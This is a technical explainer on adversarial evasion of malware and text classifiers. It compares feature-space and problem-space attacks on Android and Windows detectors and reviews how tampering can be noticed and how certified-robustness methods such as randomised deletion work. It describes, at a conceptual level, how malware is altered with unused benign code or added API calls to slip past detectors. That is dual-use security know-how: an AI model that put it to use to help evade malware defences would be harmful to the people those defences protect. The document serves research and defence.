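The condition in the second theorem is also stronger than an attacker needs. Pierazzi and colleagues require every permitted vector to be realisable because the attacker may not know which program change would produce a particular one. But a single valid object that fools the detector is enough, so a detector can be vulnerable even when the condition isn't met. In the example with four features, the attacker cannot add B alone, but the app with A, B and D still evades the detector.

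In other cases, the planned vector fools the detector but no working app can. This happens if B always needs C and D isn't available. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) makes this argument about defenders who alter malware to produce extra training data. There may be no working variant that evades a given detector, and then searching longer won't help.

Researchers who test only in feature space can't tell these cases apart. The benchmark *DeepTrust* uses has separate tracks for feature-space and problem-space attacks. The difference also matters for defence, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on unrealistic examples protected some kinds of classifier but not others.

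### Writing down a sentence

Text fits the same framework, but the difficulty is not in turning altered features back into an object. In the film-review classifier by Papernot and colleagues, the object is the review, which the network first represents as a sequence of dictionary keys. If an attacker chooses a different key for the twelfth word, the matching review is the old one with a different twelfth word, which the attacker can write down. No other word has to change for the new one to work, so η is zero.

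Pierazzi and colleagues compared attacks from several fields in this way. Four of them show how the gap varies:

| Object | Allowed changes | How the attack aims to keep meaning or function | Differentiable mapping? | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Altered letters and words | It uses look-alike letters and similar words | Yes | η = 0 |
| Windows program read as bytes | Added bytes | The added bytes leave the malicious code untouched | No | η = 0 |
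| Windows program read as API calls | Added calls that have no effect | The original calls and their results stay the same | No | η ≈ 0 |
| Android app | Added code from harmless apps | The added code never runs | No | η ≠ 0 |

The "yes" for text means only that the gradient can be computed for the word vectors. The attacker still has to search for an actual word, but can then insert it into the text without building anything else.

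The condition in the second theorem is that some object has exactly the planned features and also satisfies Γ. For the film-review classifier, any planned sequence of dictionary words is already a text with the planned features. But most such texts violate Γ, as the swap of "best" for "worst" does. The difficulty is therefore in judging a text's meaning and plausibility rather than in producing it.

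The four constraints also apply to the text attacks in the earlier sections. The available transformations are replacing words with synonyms or with a language model's suggestions. A sentence encoder is often the test for preserved semantics, and surveys of readers test plausibility. Preprocessing with a spelling checker can undo an attack based on typos.

Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how long attacks took to produce one example, which gives a rough idea of how much extra work it takes to alter a real program rather than just its features. A standard feature-space attack on a Windows malware detector took 0.002 seconds, while an attack that modified real files took 45.3 seconds, or 22,650 times as long. The difference was much smaller for text. DeepWordBug, which they class as unrealistic, took 0.15 seconds, and TextFooler, which they class as realistic, took 0.7 seconds, less than five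 times as long. Even DeepWordBug produces text that someone could send, though the text is implausible because the attack works by misspelling words.

### Where the contrast weakens

A detector such as MalConv reads a file's bytes directly, so an attacker can write a chosen byte into the file as easily as a chosen word into a review. In this respect, raw bytes are closer to text than to Android apps. The features match the file almost perfectly, which is why η is zero for raw bytes in the table. The attacker must still work out which bytes can change without breaking the program. Unlike a wrong word, which leaves a readable sentence with another meaning, a wrong byte can stop the program from running.

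*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) points out that when an attack alters a network's embeddings, some of the changes are lost in converting them back to a file, because the mapping between embeddings and files is only approximate. The same is true of text models.

Call traces lie in between. An attacker who adds a call without side effects gets nearly the planned trace, and restricting the attack to insertions makes this easier. But Digregorio and colleagues found variation between runs, so η can vary even if the attacker's changes stay the same.

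Some text classifiers have a wider gap than MalConv does. Suppose a classifier uses only a text's word count, sentence count and average sentence length. An attack that changes these numbers directly could produce 100 words, 10 sentences and an average length of 15 words, which no text can have. Models that split words into pieces can also have a small gap. If "sun", "flower" and "sunflower" are all in the model's vocabulary, an attacker may choose the tokens "sun" and "flower", but once they are written together, the tokenizer may turn them into the single token "sunflower".

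The gap depends on what the model measures as well as on whether the object is a text or a program. The sequence models in this comparison mostly keep the original items in order, so their gap is smaller than that of a detector built on computed properties.

### The test on Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested whether problem-space attacks were practical where side effects are large by attacking two detectors that use DREBIN features. The first was the standard linear model, which adds up weights as in the example above. The second, Sec-SVM, was a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. Both detectors record which components an app contains but ignore their order, so neither is a sequence model.

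The data consisted of 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. The researchers trained the detectors on a random two-thirds and tested them on the rest, which included 5,952 malicious apps. The standard detector caught 5,330 of these and the hardened one caught 4,108. The researchers attacked each detector using only the malware it had caught, because the rest already evaded it.

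The white-box attack could only add code, which it took from real benign apps. The added code never ran, so by design the malicious behaviour stayed the same. The researchers tried to produce some apps that the detector would only just classify as benign and others that it would classify as benign with high confidence.

Every altered app that the software managed to build evaded its detector in all four settings. But the software built only 89.5% and 85% of the apps meant for the standard detector, and 80.4% and 73.3% of those meant for the hardened one. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool, not to any limit in principle. That is a fair reason to exclude the failures when asking whether such apps can exist, but the build rates are a better estimate of how often this attack would have worked as implemented. Most apps took less than 100 seconds to alter.

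The result also shows that too strict an Ω can make a detector seem more robust than it is. Earlier work had measured the hardened detector's strength by how many features an attacker had to change. Evading it takes more than 50 changes on average, while a previous attack on Android malware had allowed only 20. However, changing more features made little practical difference. Apps that evaded the hardened detector were similar in size and complexity to those that evaded the standard one, and most stayed within the normal range for benign apps.

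The evidence that the altered apps still worked is weaker. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started them on an emulator. They describe this as a smoke test, which can't explore every path through an app. Scano and colleagues argue that such tests have led researchers to overestimate success rates, because malicious code often runs in the background and an app can start normally after that code has stopped working. They also find that adding large pieces of code often leaves apps malformed or broken, and they put the 2020 attack in their lowest category for preserving behaviour.

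The argument that unused code can't change behaviour holds only if the software inserts that code correctly, which Scano and colleagues question. Their attack makes smaller changes. They ran the original and altered apps on a physical phone and compared error logs and records of API calls. With this stricter test, they still report high evasion rates against four detectors. The exact success rate from 2020 is therefore doubtful, but the main conclusion that working apps can evade these detectors has held up. Cortellazzi and colleagues reached the same conclusion with 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018.

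## Who or what could notice altered malware?

Even if altered malware still works and gets past the attacked classifier, three kinds of observer could notice it: the victim whose computer it runs on, an analyst who examines suspicious files, and another automatic check.

In *I'm regretting that I hit run*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues asked 36 people to install real software, some of it malicious, on an ordinary Windows laptop and judge whether it was a threat. In a second session, participants could also see how much processor time each program used, which files it opened and which country it contacted. According to the University of Waterloo's *You're better at spotting malware than you think*, the detection rate rose to 80% with this information, though practice from the first session may also have helped. The participants knew they were judging threats, so people at home would probably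 do worse.

The study did not use adversarially altered malware, but its clues all concern behaviour, which altered malware has to keep. A victim should be about as suspicious of the altered program as of the original, and would not see the changed bytes.

Analysts see more. In *Humans vs. machines in malware classification* (2023), Aonzo, Han and colleagues explain that files are classified as malicious or not through a combination of fixed rules, machine learning and expert judgement. In the slides for their talk, they say that reading sandbox reports is an essential part of an analyst's work, and that human analysis does not scale. Such a report would not show a changed byte that has no effect on behaviour. It could show an added API call, but perhaps as one entry among thousands, and an analyst would see it only if the file reached them.

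### What an attacker may submit

How much an observer matters depends on what the attacker needs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attacks by what the attacker may submit, from most to least restricted.

| Permitted input | Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Nobody can tell the result from a given original | They found no convincing case |
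| Content-preserving perturbation | Any change to a given original, as long as its content survives | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

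Spam is content-constrained because the spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. An illegally shared document, whose readers put up with visible changes, is a content-preserving case like the boxing match.

A fake review that has to pass as a real customer's fits Gilmer and colleagues' definition of a non-suspicious input, though they do not discuss fake reviews. It is also content-constrained, because it has to praise or criticise a particular product. Malware belongs to a branch of the content-constrained category that they call payload-constrained. It has to do its intended harm, and human perception may not matter.

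People who see an input can help the attacker, oppose the attacker or do neither. Boxing fans who watch an illegal stream are collaborators, and guards who look out for disguises are opponents. Someone who comes across a compromising photograph posted to harass another person is a neutral third party. An attacker has the strongest reason to hide a change from opponents.

Both kinds of perturbation in the table start from an original that the attacker did not choose. But malware authors can write a new program, and Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that attackers would make only small changes to a randomly chosen old one. An attacker can also submit unaltered programs and hope that the detector misses one, which Gilmer and colleagues call a test set attack.

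In the Android experiment by Pierazzi and colleagues, attackers had to change more features to evade the hardened detector than the standard one. However, the hardened detector missed about 31% of the unaltered malicious apps, while the standard one missed about 10%.

There is still a practical reason to study changes to finished programs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) argue that writing malware and constructing adversarial examples take different skills, so it is more realistic to assume that the attacker starts with a working program and alters it to avoid detection.

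The focus on small changes came from research on images. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped introduce them as a simple test problem, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues tested whether they did, using images of handwritten digits and a leading defence that other researchers had failed to break with small changes. When they altered only the background pixels, by any amount, the digits stayed readable but the defence failed completely. Drawing a line at random across an image caused an error after a median of six tries.

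### Does it matter how many bytes change?

Studies of attacks on malware detectors often report how many bytes, calls or features the attacker changed. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked part of Gmail's malware filter, question what such a count means. They give two reasons why it makes sense for images and text:

1. *A person sets the label.* An altered picture or sentence is an adversarial example only if people would still give it the original label.
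2. *A person sees the input.* People usually see the same images and texts as the machine, so they would notice extreme changes even if the machine did not.

Neither reason applies to malware. Whether a program is malicious depends on what it does, whatever anyone thinks of it, so a program with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it still does its harm. Malware authors already use encryption and equivalent code to produce copies that differ almost without limit.

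A larger change is not necessarily easier to see. Nasr and colleagues give the example of comments in a web page's code. Browsers do not display them, so the page looks the same to a visitor whether 10 or 100 bytes of a comment are changed.

In the survey of 378 readers, however, texts with more changed words drew more suspicion but were no more likely to lose their label. The number of changed words is therefore some indication of whether readers notice a change, but a much weaker indication of whether the label survives.

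Nasr and colleagues are right that whether a program is malware depends on its behaviour. Someone still has to find out what the program does, and a test run can miss harm, but counting bytes would not help with that. The web-page example is more limited because it concerns only what a visitor sees. Software can read the hidden comment and measure its length, so it may easily detect a change that the victim cannot see.

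### Traces in a single file

A competition organised by Microsoft in 2020 showed that large or odd additions can reveal that a program has been altered. Defenders submitted malware detectors that had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, flag no more than 1% of harmless files and decide within five seconds. Five attackers then tried to get 50 malicious programs past each detector. The attackers saw only the detectors' verdicts, and the organisers ran the altered programs to check that they behaved as before.

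*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning defence. Before any machine learning, it ran three simple checks for signs of tampering: content in space that is normally empty, additions that were large for the size of the file, and repeated content. Of the working programs that evaded at least one of the three competing defences, 23% evaded this one, compared with 58% and 94% for the other two.

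Attacks that padded malware with content from harmless files failed against the winning defence every time. One team still got all 50 programs through by hiding the malicious code itself, which a system limited to static analysis could not uncover.

The result shows that additions with no effect on a program's behaviour can count as evidence that it is malicious. It does not show how much the three checks contributed, because the system also used several classifiers, some designed to be less sensitive to added content, and compared each new file with those it had already judged malicious.

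A larger change is more likely to trigger a check for oversized additions but less likely to trigger a check for resemblance to known malware, because it makes the file less similar to the original. There is therefore no number of bytes below which a change is safe from both checks.

A second detector can also notice altered malware. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested programs altered to fool one detector against others, including tools that look for code similar to known malware. The altered programs were generally less effective against the other detectors. The researchers conclude that combining detectors could reduce the threat.

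False alarms limit how strict an automatic check for altered malware can be. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) tested such checks on 15,000 altered malicious programs and 15,000 harmless ones. One rule caught almost all the altered malware but also flagged more than half of the harmless programs.

The equal numbers in this test make the rule look more useful than it would be in practice. If 100 of every 100,000 files were altered malware, the rule would catch nearly all 100 but also flag about 50,000 harmless files. Even a check with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the most the competition allowed, would flag about 1,000 harmless files.

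Pierazzi and colleagues found that most of their altered Android apps had statistics within the normal range for benign apps. They add that an unusual value in one statistic would not have shown that an app was malicious. If it did, simple rules would be enough to detect malware without machine learning. They describe their comparison with benign apps as qualitative, so it is weaker evidence than a test against a tool built to find altered apps.

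### Code that does nothing

Statistical checks look for unusual files, whereas program analysis can look for parts of a program that serve no purpose. A tool can report these parts or remove them before the classifier processes the program. Removing them defeats an attack that depends on them, even if nobody notices the attack.

Pierazzi and colleagues use this argument against the first attack on call traces by Rosenberg and colleagues, which they say left two kinds of artefact. The first is the added calls. A defender who knows the tricks that make a call harmless could recognise them, or filter out every call that had no real effect from the trace.

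The other artefact comes from the way the attack attaches calls to a finished program. Malware authors use the same technique for other purposes, so its presence is suspicious in itself. A change meant to make a program look harmless would therefore give a defender a new reason to examine it.

They criticise an earlier attack on Android malware for a similar reason. The attack added entries to the file in which an app declares its contents and the permissions it needs. These entries do not affect the app's behaviour, but a tool can find permissions that the app never uses and ignore them.

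These criticisms are based on how the attacks work. Pierazzi and colleagues give no detection rates for the altered programs, so the size of the weakness is unknown. They designed their own attack to withstand this kind of analysis, and no tool can find all the unused code in every program.

Ling and colleagues describe a more general approach, in which a defender rewrites a program into a more standard form before the detector reads it. This can undo an alteration without the defender having to find it first.

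On balance, program analysis supports Nasr and colleagues' view of byte counts. A tool that can recognise a piece of code as unused can remove 1,000 bytes of it as easily as 10. The important factors are the kind of change and whether the rest of the program depends on it.

### Changes across many files

A defender can also look for patterns across a group of files. Malware changes as its authors release new versions, and detectors trained on old samples become less accurate. Researchers call this concept drift. Monitoring tools check for it by comparing recent files, or a detector's scores for them, with earlier ones. Adversarial changes could shift the same statistics.

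*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) points out that drift detectors have a different purpose from malware classifiers and work differently, so attacks designed for classifiers do not affect them in the same way. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a feature-space experiment in which larger changes fooled a classifier more often but left a stronger statistical signal. It also reports that this signal can be reduced.

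Jurečková and Jureček (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, looked for change within malware families, groups of programs that share code or come from the same source. For each family, they trained a program to write readable if–then rules describing the original samples. They then altered the samples automatically and had the program write a second set of rules for the altered samples that evaded a detector.

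To compare the two sets, they applied both to the same n programs. If xᵢ is 1 when the original rules match program i and 0 when they do not, and yᵢ is the same for the new rules, the distance between the sets is

d(x, y) = (number of programs for which xᵢ ≠ yᵢ) / n

If the two sets disagree about 3 programs out of 10, the distance is 0.3. A large distance suggests the family has changed. Across six families, the method detected such changes with 92.08% accuracy. The rules are readable, so an analyst can also see which features changed.

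The method needs a group of samples from the same family, so it cannot detect tampering in a single file. The distance also measures change from any cause. An ordinary new version of the malware could produce such a change, so a change is not proof of an adversarial attack, but measuring it is still useful to a defender deciding when to retrain a detector.

Gilmer and colleagues explain why a statistical check may stop working. Any fixed method of altering inputs produces a characteristic pattern, which a defender can learn to recognise from enough examples. If the attacker's method depends on the defender's current model, there is no fixed pattern to learn. Whichever side moves second therefore has an advantage. Gilmer and colleagues note that later attacks had already broken many published methods for detecting adversarial images, and they recommend that researchers state who moves first.

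### Edit counts as a measure of effort

The number of changes might show how hard an attack is, even if it is a poor guide to who will notice them. Nasr and colleagues accept this argument and report byte counts. Earlier research found that changing a larger share of a file made it easier to evade a malware classifier. A detector that fails after a few changed bytes is therefore fragile, and researchers can also use the count to compare defences.

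A detector is weak if a few changes are enough to evade it. It may also be weak if evasion takes many changes, because those changes may be easy to make. In Pierazzi and colleagues' experiment, for example, software could quickly add all the features needed to evade the hardened Android detector.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest judging a change by the effort it takes. An imperfect malware detector can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard to alter, or if malware writers have little to gain from altering them. By this standard, a single change that requires an expert to redesign part of a program is greater than adding 1,000 bytes with a tool that takes a second.

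Query counts can also understate an attacker's effort. The leading attacker in Microsoft's competition made only 741 queries, but Quiring and colleagues explain that attackers had first used their own models and expertise to develop and test their programs, work that the query count leaves out.

### Grammar and perplexity checks on text

When malware is altered, usually only automatic checks could detect the alteration itself. People often read altered texts, but a platform can also check them automatically. In their work on hardening classifiers, Dyrmishi and colleagues say that a grammar checker can easily detect adversarial texts that contain errors.

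The study by Morris and colleagues gives some support for this. LanguageTool combines hand-written grammar rules, statistics on unusual word sequences, and a language model that checks for commonly confused words. It found added errors in 61.2% of the Yelp reviews and 52.8% of the IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler, but in only 28.3% of the short reviews of films. An attack has more chances to introduce an error in a longer text. The short reviews were also all in lower case, which made them harder for the checker to analyse.

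Six types of error were at least ten times as common in altered texts as in originals. One was a wrong verb form after words like "can't", as in "i can't compares friday". LanguageTool found 328 of these errors in 3,115 altered texts and 25 in the originals.

A platform would find these errors less useful than the study suggests, because it would not have the original text for comparison and because altered texts would be rare. If one text in 1,000 were altered and both altered and unaltered texts had verb errors at these rates, only about one in 77 of the errors would come from an altered text. The same problem made the strict malware rule impractical.

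Perplexity can reveal odd word choices that break no grammar rule. In the earlier comparison on news topics, the average perplexity of TextFooler's texts was about five times that of the originals, while CLARE's average was much closer to the originals'. A perplexity filter should therefore detect TextFooler's texts far more easily. The averages do not show how many altered texts a given threshold would catch, or how many unusual but genuine texts it would flag.

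In malware detection, a file-format rule is roughly like a grammar rule, and a test for unusual content or call sequences is roughly like a perplexity test. But harmless software can look unusual too, often because its code is compressed or deliberately obscured. Pierazzi and colleagues note that antivirus companies often label a program malicious simply because it uses such techniques.

Morris and colleagues also suggest training a model to tell real texts from altered ones, the same task their human judges did. Such a model could detect signs that a grammar checker misses. People still did somewhat better than chance at spotting reviews altered by the stricter attack, even though LanguageTool found no added errors in them.

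## How large a change can a classifier provably withstand?

A classifier that resists every attack researchers have tried may still fail against the next one. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the classifier's answer for a given input. The largest size for which the proof holds is the certified radius.

There are more than 10³⁰⁸ ways to alter a file by up to 128 bytes, far too many to test, so a certificate needs a mathematical argument that covers all of them. It also needs a measure of the size of changes that suits sequences.

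### Counting edits

The usual measure of a change's size is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. "The plot is good" and "The plot is not very good" are two edits apart if each edit changes one word. When all three operations are allowed, edit distance is also called Levenshtein distance.

Image researchers measure the size of a change by subtracting one picture's pixel values from the other's and summarising the differences, for example by taking the largest. This works only if both inputs are lists of numbers of the same length. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of ways to limit how fast a network's output can change, notes that such distances do not apply directly to text. They do not suit programs either, because adding 0.07 to a byte does not give another byte.

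Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences differ. It avoids the arithmetic but still requires equal lengths, and it exaggerates small shifts. If an attacker inserts x at the start of the call trace A B C D and drops the last call, the result, x A B C, differs from the original in all four positions, although the attacker made only two edits.

### Voting on fragments

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, adapted a method called randomised smoothing to edit distance. For images, the method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a vote. RS-Del deletes tokens instead:

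1. Delete each token with probability p, independently of the others, and keep the rest in order as a fragment.
2. Have an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, label the fragment.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The label with the most votes is the answer.
4. Classify 4,000 new fragments to estimate the winning label's share of the vote. To allow for chance, use a cautious estimate μ, which the true share exceeds with 95% confidence.
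5. Calculate the certified radius from μ and p, or give no answer if μ is too low to establish a majority.

The base classifier in their malware experiments was MalConv, the detector that reads a program's raw bytes. They trained it on fragments, because models trained on complete inputs usually do badly when large parts are missing.

The certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same, so a malicious program that the vote wrongly labels benign can also receive a large certified radius. Huang and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test files that the detector labels correctly and that have at least a given radius.

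### Why deletion is enough

The proof compares the fragments of the original sequence with those of the altered one. Suppose the original is A B C D E and an attacker replaces C with K, giving A B K D E. Their longest common subsequence, the longest sequence that deletions can produce from both, is A B D E.

The random deletions remove C from the original with probability p, and they remove K from the altered version with the same probability. Either way, a fragment of A B D E remains. In these cases, the two versions produce each fragment equally often, so the base classifier casts the same votes.

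Only the other fragments, which occur with probability 1 − p, can make a difference. In the worst case, all of them supported the winning label before the change and none do afterwards. One substitution can therefore lower the label's share by at most 1 − p. After r substitutions, the deletions must remove all r altered tokens, which happens with probability pʳ, so

new share ≥ μ − (1 − pʳ)

With two classes, the label still wins if this is at least one half. Solving for r gives

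radius = ⌊ log(1.5 − μ) / log p ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Substitutions turn out to be the worst case, so the same radius also covers insertions, deletions and any mixture of the three. The method never has to try an insertion or a substitution itself.

Most attacks on call traces only insert calls, but ruling out substitutions hardly improves the guarantee. For μ = 0.99 and p = 0.995, the radius is 134 edits if the attacker can insert, delete and substitute, and 136 if the attacker can only insert and delete.

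The argument doesn't depend on how the base classifier works, so it applies to any model. But it always uses the worst case, so the classifier may withstand much larger changes than the argument proves.

### The deletion rate sets a ceiling

With the same vote share of 0.99, a deletion rate of 0.9 gives a radius of only 6, compared with 134 at a rate of 0.995. A better base classifier could do little to increase these radii. Even if every fragment received the same label (μ = 1), the radius would be log 0.5 / log p, which rounds down to 6 for p = 0.9 and 138 for p = 0.995.

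The only way past this ceiling is to delete more, which leaves the base classifier less to work with. Huang and colleagues measured the trade-off on a collection of Windows programs called Sleipnir2, where MalConv without smoothing was 98.9% accurate:

| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median radius (bytes) | Ceiling (bytes) | Median radius as share of file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 | 0.002% |
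| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 | 0.009% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 | 0.026% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 | 0.056% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 | 0.227% |

Their best-known result, a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, comes from the 99.5% rate, since at 99% no file could have a radius above 68. By the formula, a file needs about 97.4% of the vote to reach 128 bytes. The median file had a practically unanimous vote and a radius of 137. The median was not 138 because a sample of 4,000 fragments can never prove a share of exactly 100%.

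A detector can work with one byte in 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because some clues, such as a file's size and how often each byte value occurs, survive heavy deletion, and others are repeated throughout the file. The votes also draw on different bytes, so over 1,000 fragments any given byte has a 99% chance of appearing at least once.

How much smoothing reduces accuracy depends on the data. On VTFeed, a larger collection of programs submitted to a commercial scanning service, accuracy fell from 98.9% without smoothing to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%, and the median radius was only 68 bytes. The 91% figure for Sleipnir2 therefore may not apply to other collections.

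Voting is also slow. Making and classifying 1,000 fragments of a one-megabyte file took about nine seconds at a 99% rate with unoptimised code. Microsoft's competition for malware detectors allowed five seconds.

### Favouring the malicious label

A malware detector does not have to wait for a majority. If it flags a program whenever a share ν of the fragments looks malicious, the radius for a flagged program becomes

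radius = ⌊ log(1 + ν − μ) / log p ⌋

With ν = 0.05 and p = 0.995, the ceiling for malicious files rises from 138 to 597 bytes, because an attacker must now reduce the malicious share from nearly 100% to below 5%. Huang and colleagues found that the median radius for these files rose from 137 to 578 bytes. They adjusted the base classifier to keep false alarms at 0.5%, and the detector missed about 7% of the malware at either threshold.

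For benign files, the median radius fell from 137 to 10 bytes. This trade-off works well against ordinary malware authors but less well against a saboteur who wants to cause false alarms.

### The same method on text

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, applied randomised deletion to text, with the transformer RoBERTa as the base classifier. They also extended the proof to more than two classes. If μ′ is an upper estimate of the runner-up's share, then

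radius = ⌊ log(1 + (μ′ − μ)/2) / log p ⌋

With two classes, μ′ is 1 − μ and this reduces to the earlier formula. One edit here means inserting, deleting or replacing a whole word. The table shows results at the best of three deletion rates for each dataset. The last column is approximate because it divides the median radius by the average length of a text.

| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion | Median radius (words) | Share of average text |
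|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 5.3% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 0.9% |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 2.6% |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 2.2% |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 2.1% |

These radii are much smaller than the 137 bytes for programs, mainly because texts are short. Deleting 99.5% of a 250,000-byte program leaves about 1,250 bytes, but deleting 99.5% of a 231-word review leaves about one word. Text classifiers therefore have to use lower deletion rates, which reduce the largest radius they can certify. As a share of input length, the guarantees are much larger for text (1% to 5%) than for programs (0.06%).

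The median radius is 2 for film reviews and 6, the ceiling, for spam, even though the texts are about equally long and the deletion rate is the same. The formula implies that the winning label had roughly 70% to 77% of the vote for the median review and at least 97% for the median email. A random tenth of a spam email usually still looks like spam, but a random tenth of a review may contain only the praise or only the complaints. Huang and colleagues also note that sentiment can depend on a single word such as "not".

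### What six words or 128 bytes can change

For text, the guarantee covers some changes that should alter the label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper on RS-Del, noting that changing "likes" to "hates" is one edit but reverses the meaning of a short sentence. If a classifier has a certified radius of one word for that sentence, it must give both versions the same label, so one of the labels is wrong. Six words are enough to reverse many reviews, for instance by adding a new verdict at the end. A large radius for sentiment can therefore be a sign that the classifier is insensitive to words that should change its label.

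The problem is smaller for spam, because adding or replacing six words rarely turns an advertisement into a legitimate email. In one example from the CERT-ED paper, the attack CLARE got a spam message past an unprotected classifier by inserting two words. The protected classifier had a certified radius of three for the original message, so this attack could not change its classification.

Many text attacks also change more words than the guarantee covers. To fool an LSTM, TextFooler changed 5.1% of the words in IMDB reviews. That is about 12 words in a review of average length, while the certified radius for the median review is two words.

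The vote can still help beyond that point, though without a guarantee. When TextFooler attacked the classifiers directly, the ordinary RoBERTa model was still correct on 8.0% of IMDB reviews, and the model with random deletion was correct on 54.0%. Huang and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it took more than ten minutes, which favours the slower, protected model.

For malware, the guarantee covers many changes that an attacker could never use. A radius of 128 bytes around a 10-kilobyte program includes more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files, most of which would not run. Including these files does not weaken the proof, and Huang and colleagues argue that they are hard to exclude because no one knows how to describe exactly which files behave like the original.

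But the same guarantee does not cover a program with 129 harmless bytes added, which may be no harder for an attacker than adding 12. Huang and colleagues measured the median size of the changes made by five published attacks. For two attacks it was 17 and 58 bytes, within the radius. For the other three it was about 17,000 bytes, 35,000 bytes and 2.1 million bytes, at least 100 times the radius.

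Huang and colleagues defend edit distance as a rough measure of effort for attacks that make small changes one after another, since each change adds work. This reasoning does not apply to attacks that add a large block at once, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the number of changed bytes matters to malware authors at all. A radius of 128 bytes is still better than many existing defences offer. When Huang and colleagues ran a set of hand-written detection rules on programs from VTFeed, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

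A guarantee can be more useful when it counts edits in machine instructions instead of bytes, because an instruction often takes up several bytes and the same number of edits can then cover a larger change. When Huang and colleagues deleted whole instructions instead of single bytes, the median radius was again 137, but measured in instructions, and accuracy was 96.8%.

They leave certificates for call traces to future work, and these would probably be difficult to obtain. The verdict-only attack by Rosenberg and colleagues lengthened traces by an average of 22%, or about 31 calls for a window of 140. Certifying against 31 insertions would require a deletion rate of at least 97.8%, which would leave about three of the original 140 calls.

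### Guarantees limited to synonyms

Another kind of certificate for text limits which words an attacker can substitute, rather than how many words can change. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains how the first certificates of this kind, from 2019, work.

Each word in the text has a short list of permitted synonyms, and each synonym has an embedding. For every number in the embedding, the method finds the lowest and highest value among the synonyms. It then carries these ranges through the network, layer by layer. If an input lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and its weight is −2, for example, its contribution lies between −1.0 and −0.4. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case, no combination of permitted swaps can change the prediction.

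This technique, interval bound propagation, can cover a swap at every position at once. Its guarantee could include a review with 12 synonym swaps, which is far outside a radius of two words. It also doesn't require the classifier to treat "likes" and "hates" alike, as long as "hates" is not on the list of allowed substitutes for "likes". The guarantee therefore comes closer to the definition of an adversarial example.

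However, the lists have to be short. If any word could replace any other, the ranges would cover the whole vocabulary at every position, and the method could prove nothing. The guarantee also covers only the substitutions on the lists, so an attacker can use a suitable word that a list leaves out. And a list may include pairs such as "show" and "testify", which are synonyms only in some contexts.

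The calculation also assumes a fixed number of positions, so it cannot handle insertions or deletions. Huang and colleagues point out in the CERT-ED paper that inserting a single word takes a text outside any guarantee that covers only substitutions. Attacks such as BAE and CLARE insert words.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

A fixed deletion rate wastes some of the potential of long texts, which can lose more words and still make sense. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, raise the rate with the length n of the text:

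p(n) = max( p₀, 1 − k/n )

Here p₀ is the minimum rate, and k is roughly the number of words the method keeps from a long text. If p₀ is 90% and the average text has 230 words, k is 23. A 460-word text would then have a rate of 95%, which again leaves about 23 words.

The proof is harder because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate. Huang and colleagues solved this by checking every possible combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a given radius. Compared with fixed rates, their methods increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average across four text datasets and reduced accuracy by at most 2%.

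Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by the guarantee grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 words, each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more, so this gain corresponds to only about five more word edits. The method still measures edits rather than changes in meaning, and they describe edit distance as a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

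Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid random sampling altogether. Their method, LipsLev, calculates a number G, the most that a single-character edit can change the correct label's lead over another label. If the lead is m, the radius is

radius = ⌊ m / G ⌋

The method bounds how much each layer of the network can amplify a change in its input, multiplies these bounds together, and trains the network to keep the product at or below 1. Each edit can then reduce the top class's lead over the runner-up by at most 1, so a lead of 2.4 guarantees that no two edits can change the answer. The guarantee is certain, rather than 95% likely, and computing it takes a single pass through the network.

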